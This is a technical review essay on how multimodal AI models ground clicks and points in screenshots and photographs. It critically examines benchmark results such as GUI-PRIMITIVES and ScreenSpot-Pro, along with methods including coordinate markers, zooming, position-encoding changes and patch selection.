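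Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 19 models, which included commercial models queried in May 2026. It clicked inside the right control on 31.3% of all items, and on 32.4% of a subset of 185 that human annotators had checked. GPT-5 got 26.5% of all items right, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 23.9%, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 22.0%. The only commercial Gemini model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, got 7.3%. Lists were by far the easiest relation. The best five models got 80% to 83% of the list items right, and more than a third of Opus 4.7's correct clicks were on list items.

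The table pools the clicks of all 19 models. Its last column gives the share of clicks that landed on the correct candidate, counting only clicks that landed on one of the two.

| Relation | Right control | Other candidate | Neither | No readable coordinate | Right one, if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 1.8% | 82.0% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 3.0% | 90.4% |
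| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 0.4% | 90.3% |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 0.7% | 89.1% |
| Same row or column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 72.8% |
| Visible or partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 0.8% | 55.4% |
| Inside or outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 2.3% | 54.8% |

Most clicks miss both candidates. Those that hit one usually hit the right one, except for containment and occlusion, where the result is statistically no better than chance. The alignment figure is unreliable because it drops to 52.9% if clicks close to a candidate also count. Jahin and Parvez conclude that the models generally understand the relation and that most failures come from not finding the controls.

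Weak models heavily influence these pooled figures, but the pattern also holds for the best model, Opus 4.7. On the 185 checked items, it hit a candidate only 62 times, and 60 of those clicks were on the right control.

### What a miss can mean

The last column covers only the clicks that hit something, and those probably come from the easier items. It can't show whether the models understood the relation when their clicks hit nothing.

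Jahin and Parvez's error analysis suggests that the models often didn't use the relation word. About 28% of Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's landed on or right beside the anchor, so the model apparently found the control named in the instruction but didn't move on to its neighbour. The table counts these clicks under "neither" because they miss both candidates. In about a quarter of the pairs that Opus 4.7 or GPT-5 failed, the model also gave almost the same click for both instructions, as if the relation word made no difference.

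A more basic difficulty is that the instruction doesn't name the target, so a model can only look for it by using the relation. The benchmark usefully separates choosing between two controls from finding them, but it doesn't cleanly separate finding a control from understanding the relation.

The containment items may also be flawed. Jahin and Parvez describe one target as the panel that encloses the other, yet they require the two targets not to overlap. These two conditions contradict each other, so the chance-level result for containment needs some caution.

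Another of their analyses points the opposite way from their main conclusion. The models get both halves of a pair right less often than the square of their accuracy, which Jahin and Parvez take as a sign that the relation word confuses them. But a simple preference for one side of the screen could also cause this. Suppose a model clicks correctly with probability $p$ when the target is on the left and $q$ when it is on the right. If the two clicks are independent, it gets both right with probability $pq$, and

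$$pq \le \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2,$$

with equality only when $p = q$. With probabilities of 50% and 10%, for example, it gets 5% of pairs right, while its average accuracy of 30% would predict 9%. The models do have such a preference. Fifteen of the 19 did better on "left of" than on "right of", and the average gap across all 19 was about 17 points. Jahin and Parvez suggest that the models have learned to expect important buttons on the left.

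### Near misses, small targets and the human score

Jahin and Parvez's looser standard is far too generous to support their inference that most errors on the artificial screens are slight imprecision. They base the inference on the models' far higher scores under that standard. Its circle has a radius of two target diagonals, which gives it at least 25 times the area of the target. The median artificial target fills 1.3% of the image, so the circle covers about a third of the image. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which often gives default answers, hits only 1.7% of the artificial targets but scores 61.6% by the looser standard.

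On real screenshots, the median target fills 0.05% of the image, and the accepted circle covers a little over 1%. Seven representative models score between 3% and 23% on the looser measure. Jahin and Parvez attribute the low scores to models picking the wrong element, but the circle is smaller than on the artificial screens, which could explain much of the difference in scores.

Their counts for real screenshots imply that the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.7, together made about 64 correct clicks in 580 attempts, or 11%, while the other 17 models averaged about 1%. Their description of accuracy as essentially zero for every model therefore isn't quite right for those two.

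Image size may explain part of this weakness. Jahin and Parvez shrank large screenshots to at most 1,500 pixels on the long side, so a screenshot at Anthropic's 2,576-pixel limit for Opus 4.7 reached the model with about a third of its pixels. At the reduced size, the median real target is about 25 pixels wide if it is square, narrower than one of Claude's 28-pixel visual tokens. The shrinking can't explain most of the failures, though, because only about 22% of the items needed it. Those items probably include most of the real screenshots, since the artificial screens are presumably small.

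The human score of 96.9% isn't comparable with any of these figures. The annotators chose between the two candidate boxes and never had to click on an unmarked screen. Their score is the share of items on which the majority of five people chose correctly. The closest equivalent for Opus 4.7 is 60 out of 62, or 96.8%, although the people had to answer every item and the model's 62 were in effect the ones it found easiest. People would surely do well at free clicking too, but the 65-point gap that the study reports compares scores on two different tasks.

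A model can answer some items correctly without seeing the right screenshot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.0% with the correct image, 14.8% with an image from another item that tests the same relation, and 6.5% with a blank image. The artificial screens all have a toolbar at the top, a sidebar on the left and a grid in the middle, so two thirds of this model's score may come from knowing roughly where things usually are.

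### Numbered marks, reasoning and steering

Set-of-Mark prompting, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws numbered marks on parts of an image and has the model answer with a number instead of a coordinate. A program then converts the number into a click. Jahin and Parvez marked only the two candidates.

| Model | Free clicking | Choosing between two marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
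| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

Picking one of two marks at random would score 50%, so the gains are less impressive than they look. OS-Atlas, an open model trained for screens, scores about that, and Qwen2.5-VL scores only a little higher. On lists, the marks cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 32 points, from 81% with free clicking to about chance. GPT-5 is the only one of the four models that can clearly identify the control the instruction refers to.

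Opus 4.7's 40% is stranger. It is below the 50% expected by chance, yet without marks Opus almost always chose correctly when it hit a candidate. Jahin and Parvez suggest that the marks add little to what Opus already does, but that wouldn't explain a score below chance. It seems more likely that some of its answers weren't usable mark numbers, for example because it gave coordinates instead. Jahin and Parvez don't break the score down, so this is a guess.

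As Jahin and Parvez acknowledge, this version of the method gives the model the set of possible answers. In real use, another program would have to find and mark all the controls. The model would then have to choose among dozens of marks, and the right control might not have one.

They also tested two methods that don't reveal the candidates, both only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Asking the model to name the relation and reason step by step changed its accuracy by 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant. The model named the relation correctly but then gave the wrong coordinate. The second method, activation steering, took the average difference between the model's internal vectors on items it got right and items it got wrong, then added this difference to the vectors while the model worked on new items. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which is also not significant. Neither result is strong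 evidence about large models trained to reason.

### Small icons in professional software

The more widely used test of clicking is *ScreenSpot-Pro*, which Li, Meng and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, including the design tool SolidWorks, the statistics package Stata and Microsoft Word. Unlike those in GUI-PRIMITIVES, its instructions are not built around relations.

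Its scores are much higher. Opus 4.7 scores 79.5%, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% for that model without tools. The benchmark tracker LLM Reference lists more results from developers, including one for a 2-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
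|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 92.7% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5, no tools | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.5% | longform.social |
| H Company's model, three steps | 78.5% | LLM Reference |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with zooming | 61.6% | Jahin and Parvez |
| LFM3-VL-2B | 55.5% | LLM Reference |

These scores come from different set-ups, and OpenAI reports its best score from any level of reasoning effort, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the gap between Opus 4.7's 79.5% here and its 31.3% on GUI-PRIMITIVES is too large to dismiss. Opus 4.7 hits about four out of five targets in dense professional software, so a general inability to find controls can't explain its low score on GUI-PRIMITIVES.

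Jahin and Parvez shrank the larger screenshots and asked for only the coordinate, which discourages a model from working through the relation first. Both choices could contribute to the difference in results, and the relational instructions probably also account for a large part of it. If so, the difficulty is in getting from the anchor to the target, and Jahin and Parvez attribute too much of it to finding controls when they separate that from understanding relations.

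The two benchmarks do rank models similarly. The rank correlation was 0.74 across the ten models that Jahin and Parvez ran on both, although with so few models the plausible range is 0.11 to 0.98. GPT-6 Astra came out after their tests, and its high score on ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't establish how well it would do on paired relations.

### Zooming, cropping and second attempts

The usual remedy for small targets is to locate them in two steps. The model first picks a rough region from the whole screenshot. A program then crops that region from the original image, enlarges it and prompts the model for the exact position. Li and colleagues proposed a similar visual search alongside the benchmark. RegionFocus (Luo and colleagues, 2025), which produced the Qwen2.5-VL-72B score in the table, zooms in repeatedly and needs no extra training.

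The benefit is easy to calculate. In a 3840 by 2160 screenshot, as older Claude models receive it, a 24-pixel icon is only 9 pixels wide. Suppose the program instead cuts out a region of 960 by 540 pixels whose top-left corner is at (1600, 900), and enlarges it 1.5 times. The icon is now 36 pixels wide. If the model answers (612, 333), the position on the real screen is

$$\left(1600 + \frac{612}{1.5},\; 900 + \frac{333}{1.5}\right) = (2008, 1122).$$

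Zooming also reduces the effect of errors in the model's answer. A 10-pixel error in the enlarged region moves the click by about 7 pixels on the screen, so a click aimed at the icon's centre still hits it. The same error in the shrunken screenshot moves the click by 26 pixels, so it misses the icon.

The method fails if the first guess is the wrong region, because the cropped image then leaves out the target. Cropping can also remove an element that the instruction refers to, such as the Save button in "the icon farthest from Save". GPT-6 Astra reached 92.7% without tools, so zooming probably helps the newest models less than it helped those of 2025.

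A model can also correct its click if it is shown where the click would land. H Company's three-step result is probably related, since the model gets more than one attempt to locate the target. GUI-Cursor (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that moves a cursor over the screen and learns from visual feedback. The agent can adjust the cursor based on its visible distance from the target, instead of having to get the whole coordinate right at once. This seems well suited to correcting near misses, but it should help less when the model is looking for the wrong control.

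### Rough and exact positions in photographs

Photographs have no labelled buttons, and the target may be only part of an object, such as the handle of a cup. A model can locate the target roughly and still place the point outside it.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues tested how well models judge rough position in *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (November 2026). They covered part of each photograph with a black rectangle, drew lines dividing the picture into nine cells, and asked which cell contained the rectangle's centre. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters did far better than the 11% expected from guessing: Qwen3-VL scored 80.9%, GLM-4.6V-Flash 79.1% and MiniCPM-V-4.5 70.3%. Lin and colleagues see this as a substantial ability to locate the rectangle, but the scores are modest for such an easy task. Some errors may come from rectangles centred close to a line, or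 from choosing the wrong letter for the right cell.

The main task in the study was to determine whether the rectangle hid an object of a given kind, such as another chair in a ring of chairs. Stating the rectangle's exact coordinates in the prompt did not consistently help. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on rectangles that do and don't hide such an object, fell by 2.0 points for Qwen3-VL and 4.2 points for GLM-4.6V-Flash. It rose by 5.0 points for MiniCPM-V-4.5, the model that was worst at locating the rectangle. The outputs that Lin and colleagues inspected suggest that the coordinates led the models to do calculations and rely less on the picture. So finding the rectangle's position wasn't the main obstacle, at least for the two models that already located it fairly well.

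Marking an exact position is much harder, especially when the model must match it across two photographs of the same room. *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 questions about indoor scenes. In some, the model must mark a described spot in one photograph. In others, it is given a point in one photograph and must determine whether that point is visible from a second viewpoint, pick its match there from several marked points, or give the match's coordinates. Coordinates count as correct if they fall within the target's outline, which is usually stricter than a box. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

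| | Mark a described spot | Is the point visible? | Choose the match | Mark the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5 | 92.7 | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.9 | 67.3 | 60.3 | 16.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.7 | 75.5 | 63.5 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.8 | 58.2 | 38.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 60.2 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 65.2 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.8 | 47.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

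All of these models date from 2025. The general models averaged 49.8% when they chose between marked points and 12.8% when they had to give the coordinates. Wang, Ji and colleagues see this drop as the central weakness. Part of the drop, as with the numbered marks on screens, occurs because a model can guess the right choice but will rarely hit a small target by chance.

Some of the lowest scores may reflect the coordinate format more than poor vision. Qwen2.5-VL-7B marked the right spot in 48.5% of the single-photograph questions but got none of roughly 460 matching points right. A model that was merely imprecise should have hit a few. o3's result is also suspicious, because it did much worse than a 3-billion-parameter model at marking a spot in one photograph, even though it was the best model in the table at judging visibility.

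### Three kinds of error and a test of prompting

Wang, Ji and colleagues sorted the errors in the two-photograph tasks into three types. In a frame transfer failure, the model keeps using the first photograph's coordinates when it should answer for the second. In a spatial reconstruction failure, it doesn't work out how the objects are arranged or which ones hide others. In what they call semantic-point decoupling, it identifies the right thing but gives the wrong pixel coordinates.

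They then reran the failed examples with an extra instruction suited to each type of failure. For a frame transfer failure, for instance, they told the model to use the second image as its reference. The table gives the percentage of cases in each category before and after.

| Models | Frame transfer | Spatial reconstruction | Right thing, wrong pixels | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 12 → 12 | 28 → 26 | 26 → 19 | 34 → 43 |
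| Open, over 7B | 16 → 15 | 18 → 14 | 24 → 10 | 42 → 61 |
| Open, up to 7B | 27 → 27 | 29 → 24 | 16 → 12 | 28 → 37 |

The extra instructions helped most when the model had identified the right thing. In the larger open models, they removed more than half of those errors, so these models could often find the correct position but didn't reliably report it. The real benefit is probably smaller than the table shows. The researchers reran only the failures, so the number of correct answers couldn't fall, and some answers would have changed on a second attempt without a new instruction. They also chose each instruction after a person had diagnosed the error, which isn't possible in normal use.

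A general request to reason step by step had little effect, as on GUI-PRIMITIVES. When marking the matching point, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 16.4% to 14.9%, while Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking rose from 39.3% to 42.5%. But training a model to reason may matter far more than prompting it to. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.3% and the Instruct version 6.5%. For the 30B model, the Thinking version scored 25.9% and the Instruct version 4.1%.

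### What training on points adds

Training on the task itself made the largest difference. Wang, Ji and colleagues generated 378,000 questions and answers from 3D recordings of 900 indoor scenes. They chose a point on an object in one frame and used the known camera positions to calculate where the same point appears in other frames, so nobody had to match points by hand.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on this data raised its accuracy at marking the matching point from 2.6% to 73.2%. Its accuracy at choosing the match also rose, from 34.0% to 80.1%, so the model learned more than how to format a coordinate. The researchers had suggested that frame transfer failures may need architectural changes because prompting didn't fix them. These gains weaken that suggestion, since the model's architecture stayed the same.

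But the skill it learned was quite specific. Its score for marking a described spot in a single photograph rose only from 52.8% to 56.5%. Training on single photographs doesn't seem to carry over to pairs either. Molmo-7B-D and RoboRefer-8B, two specialist models for pointing and spatial reference, scored 47.8% and 46.0% at marking a spot in one photograph but only 3.0% and 1.9% at marking the matching point in another.

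Narrow training also made the fine-tuned 3B model worse at answering questions about spatial relations. Its score on these questions in BLINK, a separate benchmark of visual perception, fell from 79.7% to 60.8%. Wang, Ji and colleagues avoided this loss in another version, CroPond-3B, by also training it on other spatial data and general instructions. CroPond-3B scored 84.0% on the BLINK questions and still marked 73.9% of the matching points correctly.

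They also tested their models on 90 harder examples from scenes unlike those in training. In each example, the model had to find a target, decide whether it was visible from another viewpoint and mark it there. One wrong answer failed the whole example. The larger CroPond-7B completed 55.5% of them.

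## Giving the model explicit coordinate markers

Training on more examples can help a model place points more accurately, but the model still has to learn which coordinates match which places in the image. RULER, which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, supplies part of that information directly by adding markers to the model's input, each with a pixel value, like the numbers along the edge of a map.

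Wang and colleagues expect the model's learned conversion of position encodings into digits to fail on screens larger than those in training, so the markers are meant to help most there. If every training screenshot is at most 1,920 pixels wide, for instance, the model is never trained to output an x-coordinate of 3,100 or to process the position encoding of anything that far to the right.

### How a marker works

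The markers come just before the image in the model's input. Each is a pixel value written as ordinary text, but it has the same position encoding as the visual token that begins at that pixel. With Qwen2.5-VL's 28-pixel tokens and the default spacing of one marker every eight tokens, the markers are 0, 224, 448 and so on.

Suppose the target is at x = 1517. It falls in the token that has 54 others to its left and begins at pixel 1512. The last marker before it shares its position encoding with the token that has 48 others to its left, so it reads 48 × 28 = 1344. The model can copy this value and add the remaining distance:

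$$1517 = 1344 + 173.$$

The remainder is always below 8 × 28 = 224, regardless of screen size. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, the markers run up to 3,808, but the model still only has to add a remainder in the range it was trained to add. The same markers work for both axes because the tokens are square.

Wang and colleagues expect the copying to be easy because language models already contain induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find a matching item earlier in the text and copy what goes with it. Here the match is between position encodings. The addition is not trivial, however. If a target is 210 pixels past the marker 1792, its coordinate is 2002, and the model has to work out the sum before writing even the first digit because the carry changes that digit from 1 to 2.

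### Uneven position encodings

Wang and colleagues also changed the position encoding itself. Qwen2.5-VL's language model uses rotary position encoding, which splits the vectors that attention compares into pairs of numbers and turns each pair like the hand of a clock. For a token at position $m$, the pair with index $j$ turns by the angle $m\theta_j$:

$$(u,\, v) \;\mapsto\; (u\cos m\theta_j - v\sin m\theta_j,\;\; u\sin m\theta_j + v\cos m\theta_j), \qquad \theta_j = b^{-2j/d}.$$

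Here $u$ and $v$ are the two numbers in the pair, $d$ is how many numbers the whole vector has, and $b$ is a constant. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the result depends on how far apart they are. The first pairs turn fast enough to separate neighbouring tokens, while the last turn slowly enough to separate distant tokens without completing a full turn.

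An image has rows and columns, so the pairs must be divided between the two axes. The standard scheme gives each axis a consecutive block of pairs. In Qwen2.5-VL, which also handles video, time gets the fastest-rotating pairs, height the middle ones and width the slowest.

In a two-dimensional example with $d = 128$ and $b = 10{,}000$, height gets the first 32 of the 64 pairs and width gets the last 32. Moving down one row turns the fastest height pair by 57 degrees, but moving across one column turns the fastest width pair by only 0.57 degrees, so neighbouring columns have almost the same encoding. If this seriously handicapped models, they should make larger errors horizontally than vertically, but Wang and colleagues don't break the errors down by axis.

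To fix this, they interleave the pairs, assigning them to the axes in turn. In the example, width's fastest pair then turns by about 50 degrees per column, and both axes get a mixture of fast and slow pairs. A text token has the same position number on every axis, so the formula reduces to ordinary rotary encoding and text is handled as before. Qwen3-VL's developers independently arrived at nearly the same design, as Wang and colleagues confirmed by writing to them.

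### What the markers add

Wang and colleagues trained all their models on UGround, a collection of about 8 million labelled elements in 775,000 website screenshots. In one experiment, which they call training from scratch, they joined an existing vision encoder to the language model Qwen2.5 7B. In a second, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and kept its standard position encoding, so only the markers were new. They tested the models on ScreenSpot-Pro and two easier benchmarks with 1,272 instructions each, ScreenSpot and its corrected version, ScreenSpot-V2. The table gives point-in-box accuracy in per cent.

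| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, tokens numbered in one sequence | 26.8 | 80.5 | 83.1 |
| From scratch, separate rows and columns | 29.2 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| From scratch, interleaved | 29.4 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| From scratch, interleaved, with markers | 32.1 | 83.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 34.6 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned with markers | 37.2 | 87.7 | 89.0 |

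On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL scored 34.6% when fine-tuned without markers and 37.2% with them, a gain of 2.6 points, or about 41 of the 1,581 targets. Wang and colleagues describe the main result as a rise from 31.1% to 37.2%. But 31.1% is the score of UGround-V1-7B, which isn't a fair baseline because other researchers had trained it earlier on the same data, starting from the older Qwen2-VL.

This smaller gain is probably real. The models trained from scratch gained almost the same amount, 2.7 points, and in both experiments the score rose in all six categories of software. The evidence for interleaving is much weaker, since its gain of 0.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro amounts to about three targets. Giving rows and columns separate encodings made a larger difference.

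Even with markers, Qwen2.5-VL missed 62.8% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, and 78.9% of those in computer-aided design software. The markers removed only about 4% of its misses. Either converting positions into digits caused few of the misses, or the markers only partly fix that conversion. Wang and colleagues don't classify the remaining errors by cause, so we can't tell which from their results.

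The paper interprets the larger gain on ScreenSpot-Pro as a sign that markers help on unfamiliar screen sizes. That may be right, but ScreenSpot-Pro also consists of professional software, which looks quite unlike the websites in the training data. Testing the model on the same screenshots at several sizes would separate the effect of screen size from that of unfamiliar software.

The appendix lists the largest image in the fine-tuning experiment as 50,176 pixels, or 224 by 224, which leaves room for only one or two markers. The number is probably a misprint, since most screenshots would be illegible at that size.

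### Spacing and cost

Wang and colleagues found that every marker spacing they tried worked better than no markers, but closer markers were not consistently better. Halving the spacing halves the largest remainder a model has to add to a marker's coordinates, so it should have helped if the models struggled with that addition. With 16 tokens between markers, a phone screenshot may have room for only one marker, and accuracy on phone screens fell.

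It also isn't established that the models use the markers as intended. A direct test would be to raise every marker's value by 100 and see whether the answers also rise by 100. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The markers add less than 1% to the number of visual tokens on computer screens and at most 2.8% on phone screens, so even a gain of 2.6 points is worth having.

### When position signals are weak

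Markers can help only if position encodings have enough influence inside the language model. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, argue that large image vectors leave position encodings with little influence. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, image vectors enter the language model with lengths of about 10 to 1,000, compared with about 0.3 to 1 for word vectors. When the researchers shuffled the image vectors, accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points.

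The shuffling test is weaker evidence than it seems. The vision encoder has already mixed some information about position into each vector, and shuffling the finished vectors doesn't remove it. The benchmarks also need little spatial detail. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with the whole image averaged into a single vector, accuracy on three of the benchmarks dropped by at most 8.5%.

Their mathematical explanation has a gap too. The attention score between two tokens is

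$$\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\phi}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the two vectors and $\phi$ is the angle between them, which depends partly on position. A longer vector therefore scales up the effect of position along with everything else. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model learns to compensate by giving image tokens less attention, which would weaken the position signal. But this type of language model also rescales each vector to a standard length before it computes these scores, so the original length shouldn't affect them directly.

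Rescaling the image vectors to the length of word vectors and retraining the model helped somewhat. On 3,000 questions about simple coloured shapes, such as whether a circle is below a square, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. Adding features from earlier layers of the vision encoder raised it to 64.8%, so detail from the encoder mattered more than vector length on this test. On photographs from the benchmark CV-Bench, however, rescaling alone scored 59.9% and the combination scored 58.7%.

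Shuffling has a much larger effect when the answer is a coordinate. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, shuffled the visual position encodings of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. The average distance between predicted points fell from 0.40–0.44 screen diagonals with normal encodings to about 0.16.

Tao and colleagues use 0.52 as the average distance between random points, but that figure is for a square with sides of length 1. On a widescreen display, random points are about 0.36 apart as a fraction of the screen's diagonal. The predicted points are still clearly more crowded than that, so a model without usable position signals tends to predict the same few coordinates.

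### Subtracting the habit

Tao and colleagues found similar clusters of errors on large screenshots with normal encodings, and they devised a correction that needs no retraining. The program runs the model once normally and three times with shuffled positions. It then lowers the score of each digit that the shuffled runs favour:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v) - \alpha_t \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3} \log p_s(v).$$

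Here $p(v)$ is the normal probability of the digit $v$, and $p_s(v)$ is its probability in the shuffled run $s$. The weight $\alpha_t$ is 0.55 for the first digit of each coordinate and shrinks by 60% with each later digit. Commas and brackets keep their normal scores.

Suppose the normal run gives the first digit a 45% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 6, while the shuffled runs all give 60% and 5%. The scores are then −0.52 for 1 and +0.73 for 6, so the model writes 6. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the model first answered (1024, 512), and with shuffled positions it answered (1024, 356). The correction produced the right answer, (659, 857).

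Successes like this were rare. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 11.6% to 13.3% for the 3B model and from 18.5% to 19.1% for the 7B model, gains of about 27 and 10 targets. The correction increased running time by 45% and 31%, respectively. It is also sensitive to its settings. With the same weight on every digit, the 7B model scored 18.2%, worse than with no correction. Tao and colleagues searched for the best combination of settings, and if they searched on the benchmark itself, the gains are somewhat inflated.

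Other details of the test affect the score far more than the correction does. In *GUI-Actor* (2025), a study of a rival method, the same unmodified 7B model scores 27.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't handle malformed answers, so some of the misses may not be misplaced clicks.

### Penalising errors by distance

Models assign lower probabilities to the digits of a coordinate than to the rest of an answer. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) reports that on ScreenSpot-V2, 71.5% of coordinate tokens had a probability below 0.6, while 78.1% of all other tokens had a probability above 0.9. Some of this uncertainty is harmless, because many different final digits give a correct click on a button 100 pixels wide.

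Ordinary training treats every wrong digit as equally wrong, so an obvious fix is to base the penalty on distance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tried two versions of this in *Phi-Ground Tech Report*. One gives partial credit for nearby digits, so when the correct digit is 5, a 4 or 6 gets more credit than a 9. The other weights digits by place, so an error in the hundreds is penalised more than one in the units. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 in per cent, with each version at the setting that did best in the small training run.

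| Training method | 50,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.3 | 84.2 |
| Partial credit for nearby digits | 60.1 | 84.1 |
| More weight on leading digits | 57.6 | 84.1 |

Both versions helped in the small run, but their advantage disappeared with a million examples. This is consistent with the model learning from many similar targets that 499 and 500 are neighbours, which would make the penalty unnecessary.

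Partial credit for single digits is also a crude measure of distance. If the target is 500, it encourages the model to predict 4 as the first digit. But training always supplies the correct earlier digits, so the partial credit never teaches the model that, after a wrong 4, 499 is better than 411.

Weighting the digits can also break the output format. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues multiplied the weight of the hundreds digit by four and the tens digit by two, accuracy fell to zero, even with a million examples. The model had begun to write answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so these zeros don't measure how accurately it located points. The versions in the table avoid this problem by reducing the weight of the later digits instead.

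### One token for a coordinate

A model can also write each coordinate as a single token instead of separate digits. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added 1,000 new tokens, one for each value on a scale of 1,000, and tried five ways of choosing their starting vectors. After 5 million training examples, the best version scored 83.2% on a Microsoft test set of Windows screens, while a version using plain digits scored 88.9%. One version with the new tokens reached only 12.6%. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the large number of new tokens, which were absent from the model's original training.

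Their result doesn't rule out such tokens in general. Yu and colleagues' small model also uses them, and it roughly matched GPT-6 Astra at grounding. Perhaps the tokens need more training than fine-tuning usually provides.

*PhysMoE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single token for a whole pair of coordinates. Its model, built for robots, has a small extra network that outputs x and y directly as fractions of the image's width and height. To feed a point back into the model, they interpolate between the four nearest of the vision encoder's learned position vectors. This gives the point a vector in the same spatial system as the image, and the model doesn't have to learn a thousand new tokens.

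Because the output is a number, the training penalty can depend on real distance. When the target is a region, such as the handle of a mug, the penalty depends on the distance $\phi$ from the region's edge, which is negative inside the region:

$$L(\phi) = \begin{cases} 0.2\,e^{25\phi} & \text{if } \phi \le 0, \\ 0.2 + 5\phi + 8\phi^2 & \text{if } \phi > 0. \end{cases}$$

The penalty is 0.78 for a point outside the region by a tenth of the image's size, but only 0.06 for a point inside it by a twentieth of the image's size. The model can therefore choose any point well inside the handle. Training it towards the centre of the region would be worse for curved shapes, whose centre may lie outside them. In a comparison on four benchmarks, training with the region penalty scored 0.4 to 2.8 points higher than training towards the centre.

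Liu and colleagues report large overall gains on nine benchmarks that require coordinates as answers. Their 4B model averaged 67.8, compared with 56.3 for the Qwen3.5-4B model they started from. Their 9B model averaged 74.2, compared with 64.1 for its starting model, RynnBrain 1.1. But they trained on about 12 million examples and didn't use the same data to train a version that writes digits, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the single token.

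The 9B model's gain is also uneven. Almost all of it comes from two benchmarks, where the score rose from 42.9 to 82.2 and from 13.2 to 62.7. The average on the other seven hardly changed, and one of those scores fell from 62.0 to 55.2. The starting score of 13.2 is suspicious because the smaller, general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B scored 37.8 on the same benchmark. RynnBrain may have been answering in an unexpected format.

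The gain in speed is much clearer. PhysMoE needs one token for a pair of coordinates, while ordinary models need 8 to 10. The 9B model produced 23.3 coordinate pairs a second on a single graphics card, about eight times as many as the fastest other model of similar size. For a robot planning a path through many points, speed may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

### Choosing a patch instead of writing a number

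*GUI-Actor*, from Microsoft and two universities, removes the conversion into numbers. The model writes a special token that means "act here", and a small added network compares this token's vector $z$ with a vector $z_i$ for each patch of the screenshot. (The patches here are the merged visual tokens.) The comparison gives every patch a share of the attention:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z^\top z_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(z^\top z_j/\sqrt{d})}.$$

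In training, every patch that touches the target counts as correct. If a button touches six patches, the model should give each of them a sixth of the attention. Unlike a model trained on single points, it doesn't have to find the exact centre of the button.

The developers compared this method with writing coordinates as digits, using the same base model (Qwen2-VL-7B) and the same data (about a million screenshots) for both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

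| Output | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected patch | 40.7 | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Point in digits | 15.6 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| Box in digits | 13.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

Selecting a patch raises scores by about 3 points on the easier benchmarks and by 25 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses large screenshots. This fits Wang and colleagues' account of what goes wrong on unfamiliar screen sizes, but suggests the problem is far larger than their 2.6-point gain implied. The models that wrote digits also got worse on ScreenSpot-Pro as training went on, seemingly because they overfitted to their training screens, while *GUI-Actor* held steady.

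The 25-point gap probably overstates the advantage, though, because 15.6% is a low baseline. UGround-V1-7B, which started from the same Qwen2-VL and writes coordinates as digits, scores 31.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, although its training data was different.

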